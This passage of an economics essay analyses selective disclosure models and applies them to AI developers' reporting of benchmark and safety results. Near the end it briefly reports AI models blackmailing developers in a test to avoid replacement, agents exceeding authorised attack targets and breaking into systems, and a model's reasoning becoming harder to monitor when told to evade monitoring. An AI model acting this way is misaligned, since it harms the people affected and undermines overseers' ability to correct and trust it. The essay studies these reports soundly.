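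However, the experiments suggest that the main model may underestimate the problem, because it assumes that receivers interpret silence correctly. In the earlier example, a sender chooses between a certain 4 and a gamble on 0 or 6, has evidence three quarters of the time, and cares only about the receiver's belief. If all receivers are rational, half of all senders gamble, and the average outcome is 3.5. If one receiver in three instead learns nothing from silence and values an undisclosed project at the average of all projects senders choose, about 83% of senders gamble, and the average outcome falls to 3.17. If more than four receivers in nine were this naive, every sender would gamble.

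Senders still get 3.5 on average when a third of receivers are naive, because those receivers overvalue projects when the sender discloses nothing. The receivers bear the additional loss, so senders have no further reason to want a way to prove they chose the safe project.

Deception-averse senders may do little to reduce gambling overall. Suppose all receivers are rational again, but 17% of senders would refuse to hide a failure. These senders choose the certain 4, because with evidence the gamble would give them only 3 on average. But their honesty makes receivers less suspicious of silence, so the other senders gamble 60% of the time instead of 50%, and half of all senders still gamble.

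Oostrom found that drug companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones, which is some evidence that sponsors choose carefully what to test. This choice of project need not result from being able to hide failures, because a company that had to publish everything would also prefer a comparison that its drug was likely to win.

In the heart trials, the measured effects of treatments also varied less after 2000, which is what we would expect if researchers choose safer projects when it becomes harder to hide disappointing results. But a change in reporting alone could produce the same pattern. Researchers who can emphasise the most striking of several outcomes will publish results further from zero than if they had to name one outcome in advance.

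Heart surgery provides better evidence that publication can change choices. Farina and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dranove and coauthors, which found that published report cards on surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. In the main model, by contrast, the sender chooses the best project when good and bad outcomes are equally likely to be disclosed. This may be because surgeons can improve their published records by choosing easier patients, unless the report cards fully adjust for how ill the patients were. The study supports the idea that disclosure rules affect choices, but it does not show that the freedom to hide failures leads to gambling.

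If the theory is right, the 2007 US law that made companies report their results should have led them to start fewer long-shot research projects with poor expected outcomes. But a fall in the number of risky drug projects after 2007 could have other causes. Journals had introduced registration only two years earlier, and approvals of heart drugs were already declining. Published failures also show rivals which projects to avoid, as in Akcigit and Liu's model, so companies could drop risky projects even if they had never counted on hiding a failure. A convincing study would need to compare similar projects that the law did and did not cover, and to separate the effect of having to report results from the effect of learning from rivals' reports.

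A laboratory experiment could isolate the effect more easily. Each sender would privately choose between a project worth 4 for certain and a gamble worth either 0 or 6. Senders would obtain proof of the outcome half the time and earn whatever receivers believed their project was worth. In one group, senders would decide whether to show the proof, and in the other, a computer would always show it. If receivers are rational and senders care only about their earnings, the model predicts that everyone in the first group will gamble and nobody in the second will.

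## Does compulsory disclosure remove the distortion?

In the main model, a sender chooses the best project when good and bad results are equally likely to become public. A law requiring her to publish everything she knows may not achieve this, because she usually also decides whether to test her project, and she cannot publish a result she does not have. Other remedies make her tests visible or tie her reward to the project's real outcome.

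| Remedy | What it changes | What the sender still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Publication of known results no longer depends on what they show | Whether to test |
| Duty to test and disclose | She also has to find out | Anything the required tests do not cover |
| Registration of tests | The receiver sees how often she tests | When to stop, and whether to cheat |
| Liability for harm, or pay for final results | Her reward depends more on the real outcome | What she publishes |

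### A duty to disclose can stop the testing

Suppose again that a project pays 0 or 6 with equal chance and the sender cares only about the receiver's belief. She can now pay 1 for a test that always reveals the result. The receiver cannot see whether she has run it.

- Under a duty to disclose, the test moves his belief to 6 or 0, which averages 3. His belief is also 3 if she has no result to disclose. She would be paying 1 for nothing, so she does not test.
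- Under voluntary disclosure, suppose he thinks she has not tested. She can then test, show a 6 and hide a 0, which gives her 4.5 on average, or 3.5 after paying for the test. He therefore comes to expect a test and takes silence to mean a 0. She now has to test to avoid looking like a failure, and ends up with 2.

So the result always becomes public when she is free to hide it, but never when she must disclose it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found the same paradox, that a seller fails to test and disclose only when disclosure is mandatory. The reason, according to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, is that a seller can escape liability either by disclosing information or by not acquiring it.

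The sender in this example would keep 3 instead of 2 if the receiver could see that she had not tested. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, shows that having to prove one's honesty also causes a loss when research produces a series of results. If the receiver cannot see how much research a biased sender has done, the sender does more than she otherwise would and, in equilibrium, discloses every result.

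For instance, suppose a researcher can test ten treatments, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Each test costs 0.2. If others can see which treatments she has tested, they value an untested one at 0.5, and she tests none. If they cannot see this, they count every missing result as a 0, so she tests all ten and spends 2. On average, others then value her treatments at 5 in total, the same as in the first case.

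Whether this extra research is wasteful depends on what the results are worth to other people. In the one-test example, suppose a warning about a 0 would save users from some harm. The table shows the average harm prevented, minus the cost of testing.

| Harm that a warning prevents | Voluntary disclosure | Duty to disclose | Duty to test and disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

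A duty to test undoes the harm caused by a duty to disclose, but it also forces the sender to run tests that are not worth their cost. In this setting, it does no better than voluntary disclosure, because silence already reveals failures. It can do better if tests are sometimes inconclusive, since a sender who is free to stay silent can then hide a failure. Henry likewise finds that mandatory disclosure can reduce welfare by discouraging useful research, but that it becomes more attractive when the sender would otherwise withhold evidence.

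The users in this example pay the sender nothing for the warning. A seller whose information makes her product more valuable to the buyer can often recover some of that value in the price, so she has a reason to test even if she must disclose the results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep silent. A mining company would have little reason to survey land before buying it if it had to tell the owner what it found.

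### The duty can still improve the choice of project

A duty to disclose can remove the bias towards risk even if it stops all testing. Suppose the sender chooses a project in private and can then pay c for a test that reveals its outcome. Under the duty, her expected payoff is

- αE(x) + (1 − α)x̂ if she does not test
- E(x) − c if she does.

Both rise with the project's expected outcome, E(x), so the sender chooses the first-best project if she cares at all about the real outcome. The public may lose useful information, but she no longer gains by gambling.

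This argument assumes that she knows nothing about the outcome until she tests. Suppose instead that a free formal test is available half the time, and that she always learns beforehand from informal trials what it would show. She doesn't have to disclose what she learns from the trials, so she can follow the rule and still order the test only when she will like the result. The receiver then sees exactly what he would have seen under voluntary disclosure with a q₁ of 1/2. If she cares only about his belief, she again always chooses the gamble on 0 or 6 over the certain 4.

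*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports a related problem with sales. Mandatory disclosure leads to the best possible outcome if the seller and buyer start out equally informed, but not if the seller already knows more than the buyer before investigating, as many sellers do.

### Product risks and liability

A firm that sells a risky product can recover part of the value of testing it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that this part may be too small to make the firm test if it must disclose the results.

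In one example, 90% of consumers value a product at 5 and the rest value it at 7, before allowing for harm. The product causes harm of 4 with probability 1/4 and 6 with probability 3/4. Production costs nothing, and each firm charges everyone the same price. Finding out the harm costs half of the firms 0.2 per consumer and the other half 1.

1. A firm that does not test under the duty sells only to the keen 10%, at 7 − 5.5 = 1.5. Its profit is 0.15 per consumer.
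2. If it tests and the harm is 4, it can sell to everyone at a price of 1. If the harm is 6, it can sell only to the keen consumers, also at 1. Its profit averages 0.325 before the cost of the test.
3. The test is therefore worth 0.175 to the firm, which is less than even the lower cost, so no firm tests.
4. Under voluntary disclosure, firms that find harm of 6 say nothing, and consumers put the harm from a silent firm's product at 5.71. This makes silence less profitable and raises the value of the test to 0.218. The firms with low testing costs now test.

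The total benefit to consumers and firms, after testing costs, rises from 0.15 per consumer under compulsory disclosure to 0.163 under voluntary disclosure. The gain comes from low-harm products, which the other 90% of consumers buy when disclosure is voluntary.

Requiring every firm to test would be much worse. The information is worth 0.225 per consumer to consumers and firms together, but the tests would cost 0.6 on average. The regulator would have to require tests only from firms that can run them cheaply, and may not know which firms those are. Polinsky and Shavell note that actual testing duties are limited. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame but not the toxicity of the smoke.

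The duty to disclose does better in another example, where the chance of high harm is only 1/5. Firms with low costs test under either rule, and the total benefit is 0.79 under the duty but 0.70 under voluntary disclosure. Under voluntary disclosure, firms can hide harm of 6, so consumers who value the product at only 5 buy it.

Regulators can also set a minimum standard for the tests sellers choose to run. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a higher standard can both improve information and reduce spending on tests. In the earlier example with values from 0 to 6, a seller who had evidence three quarters of the time chose a pass mark of 2. A minimum mark of 3 would lower the average squared error of the buyer's estimate from 2 to 1.65. It would also lower the value of a test result to the seller from 1.33 to 1.2, so fewer sellers would pay for one.

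Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes. Consumers expect full compensation, so they do not care about the risk, and the firm sets its price according to the harm it expects to pay for. If consumers can reduce the harm by taking care, the firm even has a reason to publish bad news. Liability for negligence does not make the two kinds of disclosure equivalent, because firms take the required care and so do not pay for the harm that remains.

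This solution works less well for a manager who cares about the share price. Her customers may stop worrying about the product's risks, but investors will worry about the compensation the firm may have to pay, so she still has a reason to hide bad test results from investors.

### Why visible tests may end early

A duty to disclose test results is easier to enforce if tests are visible, for example through a public register. But when every result is public, a company may stop testing as soon as further results could hurt it. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies this problem in a setting where a regulator must decide whether to keep a company's product on the market.

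The company and the regulator both want to keep the product on the market if it is safe and withdraw it if it is not, but the regulator requires a higher probability of safety to keep it. The company can test the product for free until a deadline. A test may prove that the product is safe or unsafe, or it may be inconclusive. Proof is more likely when the product is safe, so each inconclusive test makes it look slightly less safe.

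Suppose the regulator keeps products that are at least 80% likely to be safe, and inconclusive tests have already lowered a product's probability of being safe to exactly 80%. Out of 100 such products, 80 are safe. Testing until the deadline would prove 60 of them safe and 10 of the 20 unsafe ones unsafe. The other 30 would still have inconclusive results, and only 20 of those (67%) are safe.

If tests are visible, the regulator withdraws the 30 products with inconclusive results as well as the 10 found unsafe. Of these 40 products, 20 are safe and 20 are unsafe, so the company stops testing unless its own standard, the lowest probability of safety at which it would keep a product, is at least 50%.

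If tests are hidden, the company can withdraw the 10 products it knows are unsafe and say nothing about the rest. The regulator sees only that the company wants to keep the other 90. Of these, 80 (89%) are safe, so the regulator lets all 90 stay.

| Company's own standard | Products kept if tests are visible | Products kept if tests are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 safe, 20 unsafe | 80 safe, 10 unsafe |
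| 60% | 60 safe, 0 unsafe | 80 safe, 10 unsafe |

With a standard of 20%, both sides prefer hidden tests, because the company would never run visible ones. With a standard of 60%, the company tests either way, and hidden tests help only the company, because the regulator would rather lose 20 safe products than keep 10 unsafe ones. Herresthal therefore predicts that trial registries improve decisions about drugs already on sale when companies and regulators have similar standards, but can harm both when their standards are far apart.

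Even the company does not always benefit from hidden tests. If the regulator required a probability of safety above 89%, the company's silence would not be enough. The company would have to show its results, and the outcome would be the same under both rules. There is also an equilibrium in which the regulator distrusts silence from the start.

The company in this model also wants to withdraw its product if tests show it is unsafe. A company that only wanted to keep its product on the market would stop testing under either rule. Secrecy therefore helps only if the company cares about safety, and a regulator who overestimates how much it cares would give up transparency without any benefit.

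Occasional inspections may work better than complete secrecy or complete openness. Herresthal finds that when hidden tests help both sides, the regulator does best if it sees the company's results with a probability just low enough that the company keeps testing. In this example, that probability is one in seven with a company standard of 20% and one in two with a standard of 40%.

### What preregistration leaves open

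Researchers who preregister a study describe it before they run it, which makes it harder to repeat an experiment in private and publish only the success. But a researcher who can no longer try again may decide to fake the result instead. Felgenhauer (2021) models this choice in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*.

In the main example, half of all claims are true, and an experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time. The researcher gains 1 from publishing a true claim and 0.7 from publishing a false one. She loses 0.15 by running an experiment and 0.75 by faking a result, which includes the risk of punishment. The journal publishes any positive result.

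Without preregistration, the researcher runs up to four experiments and publishes if one succeeds. With it, she can run only one. If it fails, the chance that her claim is true drops to 20%, and a faked publication is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. This is slightly more than the cost of faking it, so she fakes the result. Without preregistration, she would have preferred to run another honest experiment instead. After a second failure, a faked publication would be worth only 0.72, because her claim would be even less likely to be true.

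| Out of 100 studies | True claims published | False claims published |
|---|---|---|
| No preregistration | 50 | 30 |
| Preregistration without faking | 40 | 10 |
| Preregistration with faking | 50 | 50 |

Felgenhauer shows that preregistration never stops a researcher who would have faked a result without it, and may lead others to start faking results. But it improves publications by researchers who care enough about the truth, because they run one experiment and accept the result.

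The researcher in the example only narrowly prefers faking. If faking cost slightly more than 0.76, she would stay honest, and preregistration would cut false publications by two thirds. The model is therefore a better argument for checking preregistered studies than for abandoning preregistration. The checks would also have to cover pilot studies, because a researcher who tries an experiment privately before registering it regains her extra attempts.

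### Pay for long-run results

A manager could keep full control over disclosure and still choose well if her pay depended enough on the final outcome. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, this means raising α. For a manager choosing between the certain 4 and the gamble on 0 or 6, the required weight is

α = q₁/(1 + q₁),

or one third if she has evidence half the time. Gambles that give up less value are harder to deter, but they also do less damage.

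Such a contract is hard to keep in place when shareholders who may have to sell early want to reward good news. Suppose the contract pays the manager a tenth of the final outcome and nothing for the share price. She gets 0.4 from the certain 4 and only 0.3 on average from the gamble, so she should choose the certain 4. Investors therefore value a silent firm at 4.

Now suppose she secretly gambles and obtains proof of a 6. Publishing it would raise the share price by 2 but would not raise her pay. Shareholders who are about to sell would give her 0.5 to publish a 6 but nothing to publish a 0. If she has evidence half the time, she would get this bonus in a quarter of cases, which raises the value of the gamble to 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425. She therefore prefers it to the certain 4.

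The shareholders would like to rule out such bonuses before she chooses a project. Once she has good news, however, shareholders who are selling gain by paying her, and the buyers have no reason to object because the news is true. A ban would also have to cover less obvious rewards, such as a promotion or a larger budget after an encouraging announcement.

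## Do AI developers report capability and safety results selectively?

AI developers closely fit the description of a biased sender. They test their own models, decide which results to publish, and gain customers and investors when those results look good. Much of what outsiders know about a new model comes from its system card, the report on capability and safety tests that the developer publishes with the model.

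A motive to report results selectively does not prove that a developer has done so. Turner and colleagues could prove selective reporting in antidepressant research because the FDA had a record of every trial, published or not. Researchers have no comparable record of tests on AI models. The strongest evidence therefore comes from tests run by outside organisations, which can leave some record of results that the developer did not publish. When developers run the tests themselves, outsiders can usually see only that details are missing, and there may be innocent reasons for that.

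### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators, who have called themselves LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for estimating strength from wins and losses. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a model that leads by 10 points wins about 51%.

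Developers can also test unreleased models there under made-up names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 of the site's contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7, while academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they never released. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then released one model, which took second place.

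This is clear evidence of hidden testing, because visitors to the site saw a score but not how many variants the developer had tested. However, Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they had to estimate how much a developer gains by choosing among them.

The paper first simulates a developer that tests several variants with an average score of 1200 and publishes the best one. Its best-known figure is a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants. A revised version from May 2025 gives about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, but still has the old figure in a summary. The gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants' scores differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the old figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the new one about 27.

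LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also called the original simulation's spread arbitrary. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible for identical variants. With 3,000 votes, luck typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score roughly 14 points too high. The excess also shrinks as new votes come in after the model's release.

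The two estimates differ so much partly because LMArena counted only luck, while Singh and colleagues also counted real differences between variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's operators argue that these differences are not a problem, since a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if readers only want to know how much Arena's users like the model, but many readers treat the score as a measure of general quality. If general quality and skill at pleasing Arena's voters contribute equally to the differences between variants, half of a variant's 50-point lead comes from that skill.

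The operators' argument also depends on the developer releasing the variant it tested. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

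Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site in March 2025, entering pairs of models from the AI developer Cohere. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

| Entries | Scores | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of a small model | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two variants of a larger model | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from the noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, the higher of two identical entries' scores would on average be about 6 points too high. A single pair cannot confirm that average, but it shows that noise can move a model several places in the ranking.

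The 38-point gap between the larger models is about twice what luck would typically produce, so it probably reflects a real difference. Cohere's internal tests had rated both variants as strong candidates for release. Picking one at random would have given an average score of 1078, so choosing after seeing both scores added 19 points.

Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site.

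The two sides also disagree about whether access was fair. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could test several variants. LMArena says that anyone with the capacity could do so, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It adds that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. That policy stated that the leaderboard would include only publicly available models (LMSYS, 2024). But LMArena's reply also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the earlier policy was evidently unclear on this point.

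LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 included the rule. As a safeguard, if a developer has tested a model anonymously, LMArena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This goes further than LMArena's original promise, which covered only developers that had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena's policy of April 2026 and its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* of October 2026 included the same rules.

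Fresh votes correct for luck, but readers still don't learn how many variants the developer tried. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Arena still sends private results only to the developer, who may also withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

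### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Developers can also choose between results that are all public. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which an AI system must work out the rules and goals by itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported two sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each set used a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember.

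The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same basic interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the developer designed for its model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
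|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure in its opening paragraphs. Its results table listed the figure beside 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, a competing model from Anthropic. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance".

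Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize said provides the consistent comparison between developers. On that harness, Astra led Sol by 55 points. The table suggested a lead of 92 points because Astra's score came from a different harness, which added 37 points. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human.

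OpenAI also chose to report the best score at any level of effort, and it disclosed this rule. The six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3%, so the choice added less than two points, which is trivial compared with the effect of the harness.

OpenAI also had a serious argument for its harness, which it had made before launching Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reported Sol's low official score and explained that the Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. With the two changed settings, which OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI therefore started looking for a better harness before it saw Astra's results, though after it saw Sol's disappointing ones. Its settings may well better reflect what customers will get, but a fair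 comparison would have used them for both models.

This is selective emphasis rather than concealment. ARC Prize published both figures on launch day, and the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. The Next Web notes this and concludes that OpenAI hid nothing. But the misleading comparison spread widely, and The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated it without mentioning the harnesses. The students who took selected evidence at face value in Farina and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake, although they too had the information to avoid it.

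The evidence is weaker for other changes to the announcement. The Next Web reports that Fortune magazine compared archived copies and found five altered figures:

- Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back.
- The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%.
- Sol's score on a hacking test doubled from 5.5% to 11.5%.
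- Two Anthropic scores on a health test went up.

Only the changes to Astra's hallucination rate and Fable 5.1's mathematics score made Astra look better. The other three raised the scores of models Astra was compared with. OpenAI said that evaluation results typically vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup. An AI data specialist told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed when they revise a published figure. Without such explanations, outsiders cannot tell whether a company was correcting an error or looking for a better number.

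### What safety reports leave out

A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon benefits from a low score, because a high score may require expensive safeguards or delay the launch. The developer is therefore tempted to test too little, or to publish a score without the information that would make it look alarming.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked for such gaps in three spring 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the reporting of each chemical and biological test with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to interpret a result. In most cases, two of them judged each test separately. All three then settled disagreements and asked the companies for comments.

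Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or in part, by at least one report, but individual reports met far fewer. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. No report met the remaining seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

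Leaving out a comparison can hide how capable a model is. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors Gemini. Still, a reader who saw only Google DeepMind's chart would not have known that the model performed at about expert level.

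OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. On a harder version, which required all the correct answers instead of one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version did not show this improvement in a dangerous capability. But the test's designers published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's use of the easier version is not evidence of bad faith.

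Not all of the omissions clearly favour the companies. Google DeepMind left out the experts' scores but included margins of error for the virology test, which the other two reports lacked. Several missing details, such as the number of questions, would have been easy to provide and seem unlikely to embarrass anyone. Security concerns can also justify withholding some details about weapons. The study therefore shows that readers lack important information, but not that the companies withheld it because it was unfavourable.

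It also covers only three reports, which were among the most detailed available at the time and came out before STREAM. All three researchers had helped write the checklist, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score the reports differently. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticises the companies' reasoning. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three biological tests and scored close to the maximum on a fourth, but OpenAI concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of being dangerous, without saying what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

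Stein-Perlman also argues that companies underestimate their models' capabilities because they test them badly. Other researchers repeated a set of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. The model was still not dangerous, but Meta could not have established that from its own test. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts.

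The number of attempts makes a large difference to danger tests. If a model succeeds at a harmful task 10% of the time and a user can easily tell when it has succeeded, ten attempts give the user a 65% chance of success. A developer that allows only one attempt reports 10%. On a capability test, the developer gains by publishing the best of many attempts. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts in both cases, since reported danger is likely to be too low and reported capability too high.

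Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of bad testing because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that poor testing happens, but not how common it is. One commenter on his article defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so models that pass them may still have little practical use. The commenter agreed that Anthropic should explain its reasoning.

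The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, published a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and survey answers that the institute collected up to June 3, 2026. Five of the companies answered the survey. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

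Each of the three leading companies received its highest of six grades for information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ and the other two each got a B−. In the experts' view, these companies are better at disclosing their safety work than at the work itself. The remaining six companies got between D+ and D− for information sharing.

These grades are a poor measure of selective disclosure. Companies also earn credit in the information-sharing category for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. A company could publish many documents and still omit its worst result, while another might publish few results, whether favorable or not. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute does not publish their individual grades.

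### When incidents come to light

Developers also learn about their models from accidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. Google confirmed an incident from May only after a newspaper reported it in September.

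Between June and August, OpenAI did not know about the access and so had nothing to disclose, which makes its silence innocent in the sense of the uncertain-evidence model. It then had the information for between 10 and 40 days before telling the government. A company may need that long to find out what an agent did, so the dates alone are not enough to tell whether OpenAI was investigating carefully or postponing bad news.

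Google's case looks more like withholding, because Google confirmed the incident only after a newspaper had reported it. The newspaper acted as the challenger in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, revealing a failure that Google, the sender, had not disclosed. But the delay is evidence of deliberate silence only if Google knew about the incident well before the report appeared. We can't tell from either case how many other incidents have remained secret.

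### Unfavourable results that developers published

Developers publish some results that make their models look dangerous or unreliable. OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Outside experts had found that, without its usual safeguards, the model could break into well-protected browsers through previously unknown flaws. The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks, so the finding also limited what OpenAI could sell at launch.

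Part of this was good news for OpenAI, however, because some customers want a model with strong hacking skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. The announcement described Astra as state-of-the-art in cybersecurity.

OpenAI also disclosed that, in a test without the usual safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised attack target 48% of the time. OpenAI designed the test after agents it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. But it published the figure beside the 0% scored by its newer model, Astra, so Sol's bad result helped to advertise Astra.

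OpenAI reported a finding that is harder to explain as advertising. When it told Astra in tests to evade monitoring, the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. This makes it harder for the company to detect misbehaviour and is unlikely to appeal to customers. OpenAI said it took the decline seriously. The announcement also included tests on which Astra did worse than Anthropic's models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

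Anthropic has published embarrassing results too. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that, in a test scenario, the model had blackmailed developers who were trying to replace it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's article complained that the card gave only a few lines of detail. Stein-Perlman replied that the card had 30 pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and that Anthropic had probably not expected so much attention. Anthropic later published a longer account of this kind of behaviour.

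These disclosures show that developers publish some bad results, but not that they publish everything. In the uncertain-evidence model, a sender hides only results worse than what the receiver would assume from silence, so she discloses some below-average results. A developer that readers already suspect of hiding problems can therefore gain by publishing a moderately bad result while withholding a worse one.

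## Does selective reporting push AI developers towards riskier research?

In theory, selective reporting can push AI developers towards riskier research, especially when outsiders cannot follow the research and investors reward it before anyone knows whether it works. The effect should be weaker for released AI models, because customers can test them. The studies of private leaderboard tests and incomplete safety reports show what developers disclose, but not which research they would have chosen under other disclosure rules. The argument therefore depends on how well the main theoretical model fits AI companies.

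### Developers as senders

| In the model | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Sender | The company, or a research team within it |
| Receiver | Investors, customers, regulators or senior management |
| Project | A line of research, such as a new training method instead of a modest upgrade |
| Weight on the truth (α) | The share of the reward that depends on how well the research finally works |
| Sender's evidence | Internal tests |
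| Challenger's evidence | What rivals, journalists, critics and victims of accidents can find out |

A team can be a sender because it competes with other teams for staff and computing power. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one division of a firm gets the first chance to lead a prestigious project. The division may have private information about its progress. If senior management thinks the work is going badly, it gives the project to another division.

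The preference for risk arises only if the receiver cannot see which project the sender chose. AI developers announce models and broad aims but say much less about their training methods and experiments. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publicly share some information about computing and training because that information is commercially sensitive. For much of the research that matters, outsiders therefore cannot see which project a developer chose.

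Failures must also stay hidden for a time. This is harder with a released model, because everyone knows the developer has run the standard tests and can reasonably suspect that a missing score is bad. But if a company tries a new training method and abandons it, outsiders may never learn about the experiment, so they have no reason to take the company's silence as a sign of failure.

Finally, the developer has to gain from what people believe before the truth comes out. A company is in this position if it sells shares or signs long contracts while its research is unfinished. A company that earned money only from finished products that customers had already tried would have an α close to 1.

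Frequent releases count against the theory because they lead developers to put a high weight on the real outcome, which deters all but the least wasteful gambles. Releases do less to deter wasteful gambles in research that takes years, or in work on models that the company uses only internally.

### Two meanings of risk

In the model, a risky project is one whose value to the sender varies widely. People who call AI research risky often mean that it could hurt others. The model leaves out this harm, and a project can have one kind of risk without the other.

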